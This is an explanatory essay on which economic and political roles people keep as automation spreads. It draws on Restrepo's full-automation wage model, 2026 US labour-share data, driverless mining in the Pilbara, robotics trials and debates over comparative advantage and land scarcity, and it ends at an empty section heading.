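# What economic and political roles remain for people when machines do most productive work

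## What it means for machines to do most productive work

Automation means handing tasks from people to machines. So far, this has mostly happened one task at a time. Power looms took over weaving, washing machines took over laundry, calculators took over arithmetic, and workers moved to jobs that machines could not do. Machines that can reason, see and handle objects might break that pattern, because they could learn the new jobs as well. To study what place people would then have in the economy and the state, economists have looked mostly at wages, and political scientists at why governments listen to their citizens. Some historians have also linked free land to free people, though others dispute this.

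An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a whole task without a person directing each step. A driverless truck that takes ore from the pit to the crusher qualifies, but a power drill does not, because someone has to hold it and decide where to drill. Productive work is work that produces goods or services other people will pay for, from digging copper to auditing accounts. Cooking dinner for one's own family is also work, but the figures below exclude it because national statistics mostly leave it out.

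### Most tasks, or all of them

People who argue about an automated future often have different futures in mind. In a mostly automated economy, machines do most of the work and people do what machines cannot. Under full automation, machines can do every economically valuable task, even if people still do some of them. Under complete replacement, machines do all of these tasks and nobody works for pay.

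The gap between full automation and complete replacement is easy to miss. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds it into the definitions. Restrepo treats artificial general intelligence as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of useful work. Compute here is the computing capacity that autonomous systems use up, and for physical work it includes energy and machinery. For any one kind of work, the amount that gets done is

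$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

where $L$ is the work people do, $Q$ is the compute that goes into the same kind of work, and $\alpha$ is the compute it takes to match one unit of human work. While a task is beyond machines, $\alpha$ is infinite and no amount of compute helps. Full automation arrives when $\alpha$ is finite for every task.

Even when machines can do a job with a finite amount of compute, the job may take so much that people keep doing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that matching an hour of bookkeeping takes 1 unit of compute and matching an hour of nursing takes 500. Whoever controls 500 spare units can use them for one hour of nursing or 500 hours of bookkeeping. Unless an hour of nursing is worth more than 500 times as much as an hour of bookkeeping, the compute goes to bookkeeping and the nurse keeps the job. Restrepo assumes that compute is limited at any moment but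 grows without bound, so machines would eventually take over many such jobs, though some might always stay with people.

Much depends on the premise that $\alpha$ is finite for everything. Restrepo extends it even to therapy and medical care, arguing that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks in human touch. Someone who thinks patients want a human being, and not only a better result, will reject this and conclude that the economy can be mostly but not fully automated.

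The difference between nearly full and full automation matters for politics as well as for pay. If machines do 95% of the work and cannot do the other 5%, the people who do that 5% can halt all of it by striking. Under full automation, the employer can replace strikers by using more compute, with perhaps a week of disruption. Leverage, the power to win concessions by withholding something others need, can therefore survive a great deal of automation and then disappear quite quickly as machines take over the last tasks.

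### Labour, capital and the labour share

Labour is the work people do, and a wage is the price an employer pays for it. Capital is what people own and use to produce things, such as machines, buildings, software and data centres, though economists often count land separately. Owners of capital receive profit, interest or rent. Compute is also capital. When a company replaces a clerk with a program, the money it used to pay in wages goes to the owners of the program and the chips it runs on, stays with the company as profit, or reaches customers as lower prices.

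The labour share is the part of national income paid to people for their work. It can fall while pay rises. If machines triple an economy's income from 100 to 300 and workers' total pay rises from 60 to 90, workers earn 50% more, but the labour share drops from 60% to 30%. In Restrepo's model, the labour share tends to zero while wages stay above zero. A low labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are poor, but it does mean that most income, and whatever influence comes with it, goes to people for something other than their work.

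### The roles a person has

Most adults fill several of these roles at once.

- A worker sells time and skill for a wage.
- An owner holds land, shares or machines and lives partly or wholly on what they bring in.
- A customer decides what to buy, and so what is worth producing.
- A taxpayer supplies the state with money.
- A soldier supplies it with force, or refuses to.
- A voter helps to choose who governs.
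- A settler leaves for a frontier, meaning territory or resources newly open to settlement or use, where established owners and governments have little hold.

Most of these roles have so far depended on people being needed. This is clearest for workers, since most employers pay them only because they need their labour. Customers depend on it too, because most of them get their money by working. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, put US consumer spending at around 70% of gross domestic product (GDP) and point out that this spending depends mainly on people's ability to do useful work. In their example, farmers, hauliers and baristas supply a cup of coffee mostly out of self-interest, and the drinker can pay for it because the drinker also has a job. Taxes also come largely from wages. New colonies wanted settlers because they were short of workers, and the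 old countries disliked losing them.

By law, people can own property and vote whether or not they are useful. But most households bought what they own with wages, and it is disputed whether the vote would have spread so far if governments had not needed the people who cast it, or would last if governments stopped needing them.

Kulveit and colleagues, on one side of that dispute, distinguish explicit influence, such as voting, boycotting or choosing what to buy, from the implicit influence people have because economies and states need their labour and thought. They claim that implicit influence has done more than people notice to keep institutions roughly in line with what people want, and that explicit influence would weaken without it. For instance, a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens.

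The argument is plausible, but as its proponents partly acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society that did not rely on human labour. That would explain why people overlook the implicit influence. It also means that evidence that this influence matters has to come from history and from partial cases, such as states that live on oil revenue.

### Being needed, being valued and having power

Discussions of automation tend to treat being needed, being valued and having power as the same thing. A person is needed when others would lose something they could not easily replace if that person stopped contributing. A person is valued when others want that person, or what that person does, even though a substitute exists. A person has power when they can change what others do, including when those others would rather not.

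The plantations of the American South could not have run without the enslaved people who picked the cotton, yet those people had almost no power because law and violence kept them from withholding their work. A newborn baby is valued about as much as anyone can be, though nobody needs its services. An heir who lives on dividends may have a say in how large companies behave, even though those companies don't need the heir to work.

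Being needed gives people power only if they are free to refuse work. People can also have power without being needed, as heirs to fortunes do. Optimists about automation have a decent case here, because most retired people in rich democracies do no paid work, yet they vote, draw pensions and influence politicians. Perhaps everyone could live like that. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and whom the state still needs, so it is hard to know how much of the pensioners' security depends on other people being needed.

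People can also be wealthy without having power. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people live comfortably on shares, public payments or a basic income, and may be richer than today, but have no say in a growing part of the economy. They distinguish this from absolute disempowerment, in which machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until even necessities are hard to afford. A political theorist would probably object to the milder condition, even though an economist who looks only at living standards would not.

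### Where things stand in late 2026

AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, now write software and deal with customers' enquiries. Driverless trucks haul ore at some mines, and robots do much of the welding in car plants. But no country is close to full automation. In November 2026, 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job and 4.0% of the labour force was unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report (Payrolls and Unemployment)* (2026), which compiles official figures. With 6.9 million people unemployed, that puts the number at work at roughly 165 million.

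*U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that economists had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs in the same month. Unemployment fell anyway, because people left the labour force, which shrank by 1 million over the year. In *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, Rainey (2026) found that some analysts were pleased and others alarmed. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wanted a job had one and employers were running out of people to hire. If Weinberg is right, Americans are needed as much as ever. AI may even be adding to the demand for them, since Rainey credits investment in it with helping factories to add 13,000 jobs. Still, the unemployment rate is a poor warning sign of automation. It counts only people who are looking for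 work, so it would stay low if people who lost their jobs to machines gave up looking.

The labour share has fallen more clearly. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total that people and firms earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP. According to the article, 2026 is on track to be the first year that the share is below half since records began in 1929.

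The year 2026 would be the first below half since 1929, not the first on record, because the official series behind that figure, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2025), puts 1929 at 49.5%. The share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was still 56.6% in 2000. The Bureau's September update, *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026), gives 50.9% for 2025 and lowers the figure for 2024 from 51.9% to 51.4%. The long decline is well established, but the fall below half is less certain, because an upward revision of the same size would carry 49.6% back above half.

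A separate official measure also shows a decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, put the labour share at 52.7% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that the US labour share had been remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century, but that has not been a good description of either official measure for some time.

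Whether pay itself has fallen depends on the measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly compensation, including benefits, rose 0.7% after inflation over the year to the third quarter. By Rainey's account, hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than before.

None of this shows by itself that AI is the cause. Employees' share of gross domestic income has fallen 7 percentage points since 2000, and nearly 5 of those points were lost by 2022, before companies had much generative AI to use. Marketplace's *Workers used to earn about two-thirds of the income their labor generates* (2024) attributes the fall to globalisation and declining union membership as well as automation. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, gave a similar list in a November 2026 speech, summarised in EconoTimes' *US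 labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). He said research points to technology that reduces the demand for workers, industries with fewer and larger firms, and weaker bargaining power. He added that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the fall, though a downward trend remains after adjusting for them.

Some observers do see automation as the main cause of the labour share's decline. An analyst whom Fortune (2026) quoted in January said that machines were replacing people "bit by bit" and concentrating income, but conceded that the data were very mixed. The particularly steep decline over the past year fits that view, but it also fits other explanations. For example, enormous profits at the companies that sell AI and its chips would lower the labour share even if no worker lost a job to a machine. Barr saw signs that AI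 was substituting for younger, less experienced workers in some sectors, but "relatively little displacement" overall, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). To settle the matter, economists would have to compare firms and occupations that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't, because the national labour share alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Half of the national income is also still a large share, and most of the roles listed above still have their old support. As that support disappears, it is unclear what people can earn from work that machines could also do or from things they own, what power they will keep over firms and governments that could manage without them, and whether they can still leave and start again elsewhere if they dislike the terms they are offered.

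## What people still do in automated mines and factories

The iron-ore mines of Western Australia's Pilbara region are among the most automated workplaces in heavy industry. The mining company Rio Tinto began using driverless machines there in the late 2000s. It had 73 driverless trucks in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *Mining 24 Hours a Day with Robots* (2016). When a reporter visited for the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*, it had more than 360, about 84% of its trucks. Evans, in *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce*, now puts the share above 90%. Roy Hill, another Pilbara mine, finished converting all 78 of its trucks to driverless operation in late 2025.

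The Pilbara still employs more than 64,000 mine workers, about half of all those in Western Australia, according to *Digitalization, the Changing Mobility Equation and Regional Development* (Storey, 2025).

### From the pit to the port

Rio Tinto's *Automation* describes drones that survey the pit, mapping it in three dimensions and checking its high walls for cracks so that people don't have to stand underneath. Surveyors, geologists and mining engineers still turn the maps into a plan. *New Tech, New Deal* (2021), a study by the Canadian policy institute IISD, predicts that drones will help these professions but make prospectors redundant.

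Rio Tinto has about 40 autonomous drills in the Pilbara that bore holes for explosives. One controller in Perth, about 1,500 km to the south, can plan a whole shift for up to eight of them, so five people could run every drill at once. Jess Cowie, whom the BBC met in Perth, used to operate a drill at the mine and now does the same job without the dust, the noise or the time away from family.

Special trucks calculate how much explosive each blast hole needs and pump it in. After the blast, someone has to check that the ground is safe. At Rio Tinto's Oyu Tolgoi mine in Mongolia, a crew used to spend about 45 minutes walking over the loose rock while work stopped within 500 metres. The crew now uses a drone, which saves about 15 minutes per blast.

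People in cabs still load the broken ore. Trucks are easier to automate than most mining machines because they repeat the same routes in a closed area. When the BBC visited, Komatsu and Caterpillar were still developing excavators, loaders and bulldozers that need no crew.

A loaded truck follows a preset GPS course to the crusher and stops if its lasers and radars detect an obstacle. Some trucks also stop when the road is rough. Each controller in Perth looks after about 25 trucks, so at any time about 15 people can supervise a fleet that would otherwise need more than 360 drivers. Those 15 don't include the people at the mine who work around the trucks. Anyone who drives into the trucks' zone needs a vehicle with precise GPS, and a controller checks by radio that the vehicle shows up on the system.

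Some rocks are too big for the crusher, so a worker in Perth breaks them with a mechanical arm that is remote-controlled rather than autonomous. "I get to play video games for a living," one of these workers said in an article that Rio Tinto published.

Rio Tinto's trains are closer to full automation. Staff in Perth set the route, and computers drive a 2.4 km train across the desert and over 42 public level crossings, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. A round trip averages 800 km and takes about 40 hours, including loading and unloading. Rio Tinto monitors the trip through cameras on the locomotives. When heavy rain hit part of the network, schedulers in Perth sent trains to the parts still dry, Mining Monthly reported. Staff in Perth also control equipment at the ports.

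According to Storey, the Perth centre had 400 employees in 2013 and 800 by 2019. Even allowing for several shifts, truck controllers can be only a small part of that number. Most of the others work on the trains, plants, ports and schedules for the mines, which now number 17. Greater Nammuldi, the group of three mines that the BBC visited, has more than 50 driverless trucks but still has about 400 people on site at any one time.

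### Factories with few people on the floor

Factories can automate further, because engineers can design the building, the machines and the product to suit one another. In 2024 the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Changping, a district of Beijing. The company said the factory could run around the clock with no production workers on the floor and make more than 10 million phones a year. Such plants are called dark factories because nobody needs the lights on. But technicians still have to repair the machines, engineers have to set them up for each new model, and Xiaomi buys many of the parts from suppliers that employ workers.

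Car plants still use many people to fetch and sort parts. In November 2026, Parada (2026) announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* a Google DeepMind model that controls robots, including one that had been doing this kind of work in a trial at Mercedes-Benz. The robot, a humanoid built by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed them. It worked on active lines at Kecskemét in Hungary and Sindelfingen in Germany, and succeeded 96% of the time. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of extra training had improved the model markedly and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line.

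The 96% figure is hard to judge because DeepMind did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line was moving, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the figure refers to single brackets, and if each container holds 20 and mistakes are independent, the robot would fill only about 44% of containers correctly ($0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$), and a person would have to check them all. If it refers to whole containers, only one in 25 would need correcting, and one worker could perhaps look after several robots.

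A robot can do one task well and a similar one badly. When DeepMind tested an earlier model on Apptronik's robot with five-fingered hands, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It completed a dustpan task 32% of the time. DeepMind reports that its newer model's success rates are 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, but even doubling the dustpan rate would only bring it to 64%.

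The trial also does not show what the robot cost per hour, who corrected its mistakes, or whether Mercedes-Benz needed fewer people. The robot's range of tasks is new. A welding robot only welds, but the model behind this one also served food with tongs, tied bows on gift boxes and transferred liquids with a pipette in DeepMind's tests. If a few weeks of training are enough for each new task, workers who lose one job to a robot will have less time before a robot learns their next one.

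### The jobs that remain

Most of the work left to people in these mines and factories is repair, handling exceptions, planning, safety and taking legal responsibility. Nobody seems to have published a count of the people doing each, so the evidence on which kinds of work are growing is patchy.

Repair work looks fairly secure for now. Rio Tinto estimated that each driverless truck ran about 700 hours more in 2018 than a conventional one, and a truck that runs longer wears out sooner. Faults are also less predictable than haul roads, and Evans lists maintenance among the tasks that are harder to automate. Robots that struggle to screw in a light bulb probably won't be replacing gearboxes soon. Even so, the Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian training body, projects that the number of welders and flame cutters will fall by more than 10% by 2028, along with the number of truck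 drivers. At one Pilbara mine, software already logs the maintenance requests that workers used to enter.

As machines improve, each one leaves people fewer exceptions to handle, meaning cases it cannot deal with alone. If trucks needed help half as often, a controller could look after 50 of them instead of 25. The number of controllers can still grow if the number of trucks rises faster than the need for help per truck falls, which may be happening now. The BBC article counted just over 2,000 driverless haul trucks worldwide, and Evans gives a figure of more than 3,800 for 2025.

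The remaining exceptions can be hard to handle. Robin Burgess-Limerick, a professor at the University of Queensland who has analysed incidents with autonomous mining equipment, told the BBC that controllers risk having more to do than they can cope with. Evans quotes Sharon Parker, who studies technology and work, comparing controllers to airline pilots who "forget how to fly" because the autopilot does it for them. Airlines now make pilots practise, but a mine that has got rid of its drivers will find that harder, because new controllers may never have driven a truck.

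Planning work has grown so far, and the Perth centre is the best evidence. In a 2021 study, IISD expected automation to create well-paid jobs in engineering and information systems, and considered highly skilled workers at low risk. But AI agents could not do much office work then. A scheduler who reroutes trains around a flood works entirely on a screen, so that job may now be easier to automate than changing a truck's tyres.

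Mining companies most often give safety as their reason for automating. According to the mine-safety journal AMSJ, BHP told investors that its driverless Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines with drivers. It is plausible that people are safer a thousand kilometres from the trucks. But the figure comes from BHP and covers collisions, not injuries, and the mines may differ in other ways.

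WorkSafe WA's *Quarterly Performance Snapshot for the Western Australian minerals sector* (2026) records no deaths in the first three months of 2025, 143 injuries that kept people off work and 236 that limited what they could do. It doesn't separate automated mines from the rest, so it can't show whether they are safer. Automation also creates new dangers. In the Pilbara, a driverless train ran into the back of a broken-down one while workers were repairing the front, though they got away in time. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) cites several reports that industrial injuries increased after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. So people still have to look for hazards, although fewer are exposed to them.

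Legal responsibility is the one job that better machines do not take away by themselves. Western Australia has had a code of practice for autonomous mining since 2015, which courts can admit as evidence. The law firm MinterEllison explains in its *NSW worker-protection guideline* that a company may break safety law if automation increases the risk to workers. Perlo and colleagues point out that it is less clear who should pay when a highly autonomous robot does harm, and they want governments to clarify the rules. Whatever the rules are, legal responsibility won't employ many people, because one manager can be responsible for 500 trucks as easily as for 50.

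### Why there have been so few layoffs

Rio Tinto maintains that none of its workers has lost a job because of automation. It moved drivers to the control room, to excavators or to mines that still had manual trucks. *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force* (Haslam McKenzie, 2023) found that the net effect on Australian mining jobs had been negligible, because output kept growing and companies were short of workers. Recent estimates are consistent with this. *Automation and FIFO* (Thomas) estimates that more than 100,000 Australians fly in and out of remote sites for work, mostly in mining, and one company that provides services to such sites reported that the number of these workers grew 15% in 2025. Rio Tinto planned 600 permanent jobs even at Koodaideri, a mine it designed around the latest technology, according to Mining Weekly's *Australian miners embracing automation in quest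 for improved safety, efficiency*.

However, a company can need fewer people per tonne of ore without laying anyone off. It hires fewer drivers than it would have, and counts of lost jobs don't include the people it never hired. Suncor, a Canadian oil-sands company, estimated in 2018 that 150 driverless trucks would remove 500 driving jobs and create 100 others. Shane Roulstone, who represents Pilbara mine workers, told the BBC that the Pilbara would eventually lose jobs too, because "it is just the mathematics of it". He is probably right, unless total output keeps growing as fast as output per worker.

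It is unclear how many drivers move to the control rooms. BHP claimed that more than half of the control team at Jimblebar used to drive heavy vehicles, but researchers cited by Haslam McKenzie found that less than 10% of the workforce at BHP's Brisbane centre had come from the mines. At the Boddington gold mine in Western Australia, some employees chose to leave rather than retrain.

The workers who remain may have more leverage than the drivers did. Rio Tinto runs 17 mines, a railway and its ports from one building. Until machines can do the controllers' jobs too, a strike there could hold up far more ore than a strike at a single pit.

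Mining companies have found other ways to weaken their workers' leverage. In the 2000s, several coal companies in Queensland hired only people who lived outside the mining region, which Storey thinks was a tactic to limit strikes and union power. In 2017 the state banned the practice on certain projects.

### The bargain with people who live near a mine

A mine brings dust, noise, traffic and strangers, and eventually it runs out. IISD's study describes local jobs and local purchasing as a kind of "payment" for putting up with this. They matter much more to the surrounding area than taxes do, especially in poor regions with little other industry. When a controller's job in Perth replaces a driver's job at the mine, the wage goes to someone in Perth instead of someone in the village next to the mine.

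The Pilbara shows less of this damage than one might expect. Haslam McKenzie found little change in the workforce or population of Australian mining towns after automation. But many of the Pilbara's miners already lived in the suburbs of Perth and flew to work, so the towns had fewer resident miners to lose. Automation is likely to do more harm where mines hire from nearby villages. IISD expects the worst losses among semi-skilled local people such as drivers, who would struggle to qualify for the new jobs. In Canada, Indigenous workers hold many of the jobs driving heavy equipment. They also often work in the camps where miners sleep and eat, and a mine with fewer miners needs fewer camp staff.

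Many Canadian mines have agreements with local communities that set out what benefits the mine will provide. In 2006, 78% of spending by the Ekati diamond mine in the Northwest Territories went to Aboriginal and northern-owned businesses. In 1987, before such agreements were common, only 23% of the Lupin gold mine's spending went to firms based in the Northwest Territories. These are different mines, and northern businesses had two decades to grow in between, so the agreements may not explain the whole difference, though Storey credits them with a good part of it. But much local purchasing depends on the size of the workforce, because a mine with fewer workers buys fewer meals and uniforms.

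Governments could require mines to hire and buy locally, but IISD's study calls this aiming at "a sinking target", because a 50% local hiring quota provides fewer jobs as the workforce shrinks. They could instead rely on taxes and royalties. Royalties are charged on the ore, so unlike payroll taxes, they don't fall when mines employ fewer people. A tax on the extra profits from automation is less dependable, because once every mine has driverless trucks, competition may lower prices and eliminate those profits. Storey notes that mining taxes and royalties usually go to state or provincial governments, which don't always return them to the places that bear the costs.

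For that reason, Storey expects communities to ask for benefits that don't pass through a distant treasury, such as part ownership of the mine, payments linked to its performance, or training for work outside mining, such as health care. Shares in a mine bring in less when the price of ore falls, but that income doesn't depend on how many community members the mine employs.

Landowners are in a stronger position than drivers because a company can replace drivers with machines but has to mine the ore where it lies. IISD's study suggests that companies may even hold back from automating where they fear losing local people's goodwill.

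How much this is worth depends on whether landowners can refuse a mine. In Australia, Indigenous groups with court-recognised traditional rights to land can usually negotiate over a mine but not veto it. In 2020 Rio Tinto, with the state government's permission, blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in the Pilbara that people had first used some 46,000 years earlier, against the wishes of the traditional owners, the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. In 2025 the traditional owners signed a co-management agreement with the company that gives them a role in planning mines on their land from an early stage, and they will keep that role even if Rio Tinto no longer needs any of them as drivers.

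## What human work earns once machines can do all of it

Most people who still work in automated mines have jobs because no machine can yet do their work at a reasonable cost. Full automation would remove that reason. In Restrepo's model, people still earn a wage, possibly higher than before AI, although many people expect wages to fall to almost nothing. But the wage depends on what it would cost to have a machine do the work, and most of the economy's growth goes to others.

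The model builds on the equation given earlier, in which people do some of each kind of work and compute does the rest. Restrepo adds a rule that turns this work into output. The rule can take almost any form with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every kind of work doubles output. Restrepo also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers earn their marginal product, which is the output that would be lost if they stopped working.

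Compute also has to keep growing without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about $10^{21}$ operations per second and could one day reach $10^{54}$, while a human brain performs the equivalent of $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$. By these estimates, eight billion brains still have at least 80,000 times the capacity of all computers, but they would add almost nothing to the total if computers reached $10^{54}$.

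### Bottleneck work and supplementary work

Bottleneck work must expand, or become ever more expensive, for the economy to keep growing. Restrepo's candidates include producing food and energy, delivering goods, advancing science and policing. Supplementary work is valued but can stay fixed in quantity while the economy grows. His candidates for this group are arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, judging court cases and perhaps academic economics. Readers might be disappointed if the number of new novels never rose again, but the economy could keep growing. Without an increase in electricity production, however, growth would stop or electricity would become extremely expensive.

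Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. Suppose that people alone delivered goods while compute did everything else. The number of people is fixed, so deliveries would stay flat while everything else multiplied, and each additional delivery would become increasingly valuable. Eventually it would be worth more than the compute needed to make it, and someone would use compute for deliveries too. The value of supplementary work doesn't keep climbing, so it may never become worthwhile to use machines for it, even though they could do it.

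People can keep doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but they lose the extra pay they earned when only they could do it.

### Why output becomes a sum

Before full automation, compute makes people more productive. In a simple model, output equals the square root of the product of compute and labour, and workers get half of output however much compute there is. With 100 workers, increasing compute from 100 units to 10,000 raises output from 100 to 1,000 and the wage from 0.50 to 5.

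Full automation breaks this link. If it takes $\alpha$ units of compute to do an hour of someone's work, then having that person for an hour is as good as having $\alpha$ more units of compute. One can therefore convert everybody's work into compute and add it to the real compute. Because of constant returns, output is proportional to the total:

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

Here $Q$ is compute, $H$ is human work measured in units of compute, and $A$ is the output that one more unit of compute produces. Restrepo's full equation has another term for people in supplementary work that machines don't do, but these people add less to output than the compute needed to do their work would.

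A worker who can do several jobs earns a wage set by the one that would take the most compute to replace. In the earlier example, replacing an hour of bookkeeping took 1 unit of compute and replacing an hour of nursing took 500. Someone who can do both should work as a nurse, which frees 500 units for other uses, and will earn $500A$ an hour.

Now let $A$ be 1, and take 100 workers who are each worth one unit of compute.

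| Compute | Output | Wage | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 1 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1 | 100 | 1% |

Output grows about fiftyfold, and nobody takes a pay cut. But all 9,900 units of extra output go to whoever owns the compute.

The same limit applies to supplementary work. If a hotel receptionist's wage rose above the cost of the compute that could replace the receptionist, the hotel would switch to compute. These workers earn less than that cost because so many people can do the work, so replacing them with compute isn't worthwhile.

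The wage in the table never rises because the table holds technology fixed. Restrepo also considers an economy in which machines do science, so that more compute brings better technology as well as more work. The wage then rises in proportion to the level of technology. If compute grows at a rate $g$, technology grows at $g/\beta$, where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and output grows at $g + g/\beta$. With $\beta = 2$ and compute growing 20% a year, wages would rise 10% a year and output 30%, so the labour share would still fall towards zero.

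### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation with David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least. Compute used for bookkeeping can't also be used for nursing, so people will always have something useful to do. This is correct, and it is why wages in the model stay above zero.

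In a fully automated economy, people may specialise in certain tasks, but machines will do those tasks too, even the essential ones. Restrepo points out that Ricardo's two-country example implies only that at least one country specialises. A small island that is relatively good at growing bananas may grow nothing else. But it can't supply a whole continent, so the continent grows bananas too, and the islanders have to accept the continent's price. People will be in the same position as the islanders. Even if they all work as nurses, machines will nurse as well, and the cost of a machine nurse will set the wage.

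Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that the wage is enough to live on. A reply to the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless* explains that the principle determines who should do which task, "not what anyone gets paid". It adds that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, even though they too have a comparative advantage in something. Another post on the forum, *On comparative advantage and AGI*, compares people to horses, which we still keep for entertainment but in far smaller numbers than before the car.

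### The zone without AI

Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much under full automation as they did before AI. Suppose 1% of the workforce, with a representative mix of skills, moved to a zone where they produced things exactly as people did before AI. Because of constant returns, they would produce 1% of the old economy's output. The rest of the economy would lose their contribution, which in a competitive market equals their current wages. Competitive markets already maximize total output, so the zone can't produce more than the rest of the economy loses. Current wages must therefore be at least as high as the old ones.

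An example makes the proof easier to believe. Suppose each person produced and earned 1 before AI, and AI has pushed the wage down to 0.70. Anyone could then hire people at 0.70, have them work the old way, sell what they make for 1 and keep 0.30. Other employers would do the same and bid the wage back up to 1.

Caselli and Manning (2019) showed in *Robot arithmetic* that, under assumptions they consider plausible, new technology is unlikely to lower every worker's wage. It raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as they have.

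Restrepo's result is about total wages, so some people could still lose a great deal. It also compares that total with wages in an economy that has no compute, unlike today's. The proof assumes that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs farmland, it has to outbid the AI economy for that land.

### When land is scarce

Suppose that output depends on work and land:

$$Y = N^{0.8} \times T^{0.2}$$

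$N$ is labour plus compute, measured in the same units, and $T$ is land, fixed at 100. There are 100 workers. Compute starts at zero and then rises to 900 units.

| | $N = 100$ | $N = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 631 |
| Wage | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Total wages | 80 | 50.5 |
| Land rent | 20 | 126.2 |
| Wages plus land rent | 100 | 176.7 |
| Income from compute | 0 | 454.3 |

Output is more than six times higher, but the wage falls by 37% because each worker now shares the land with nine machines. The zone without AI no longer helps workers. A worker there with one unit of land still produces 1, but the rent on that land has risen from 0.20 to 1.26, so the output no longer covers the rent.

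The proof still holds in a weaker form. Wages and land rent together rise from 100 to about 177, and Restrepo shows that their sum can't fall below its level before AI. The chapter concludes that AI can't make us collectively worse off, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But land is much less evenly distributed than labour, since every worker owns one worker's labour. If the 100 workers own equal plots, each one's income rises from 1 to 1.77. If a single landlord owns all the land, the workers lose 37% of their income while the landlord gets six times as much as before. In this example, workers as a group gain only if they own more than about 28% of the land.

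Restrepo expects AI to help expand the supply of both land and energy. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, a response published with the chapter. They argue that inputs human work can't readily produce, such as rare earth minerals, could limit growth whatever AI can do. For the original result to hold, they say, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

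How far the wage falls depends on how much land matters in production. With an exponent of 0.05 for land instead of 0.2, the same tenfold increase in $N$ would cut the wage by only 11%. Better technology could also offset the fall. With the original exponent of 0.2, productivity has to rise 58% each time $N$ grows tenfold to keep the wage constant.

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argues that technology will eventually lose this race. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So growth must eventually slow, while machines go on competing with people for land and energy. In an economy of people alone, wages can't stay below what a person needs to survive, because workers would starve until labour became scarce again. Machines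 remove this floor, and the limit then depends on how much energy a machine needs, which could be much less than a person needs.

Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He doesn't expect people to starve, because they could live on dividends, welfare or charity. The long-run argument is strong, but it depends on physical limits that are thousands of years away, so it is weak evidence about the next 20. The 20-year forecast needs a different argument, that companies could add AI workers much faster than factories, roads and railways. For a while there would be too many workers, most of them artificial, for the available equipment. That could happen, but AI could also make building factories and railways faster, as Barnett acknowledges.

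Problems worth solving could also become scarce. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, describes an economy with more compute than tasks to use it on. Some compute sits idle, so its price falls to zero and people can't earn anything by doing work that saves compute. Everyone who knows less than the AI loses their job, and income goes to whoever owns the scarce opportunities. This can't happen in Restrepo's model, where more compute always produces more output.

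For this to happen, creating new tasks must also cost more than machines can earn by doing them. That cost includes specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and settling who is liable. Garicano thinks vast numbers of problems remain unsolved in areas like medical care, education and science, so a permanent shortage of tasks seems unlikely. But if the law required a person to take part in every task, all the income would go to labour even if compute were free. Radiologists are in a similar position. AI beat some of them on benchmarks as early as 2017, yet their pay has reached record highs, partly because someone has to be liable for the diagnosis.

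### Wages that rise and then collapse

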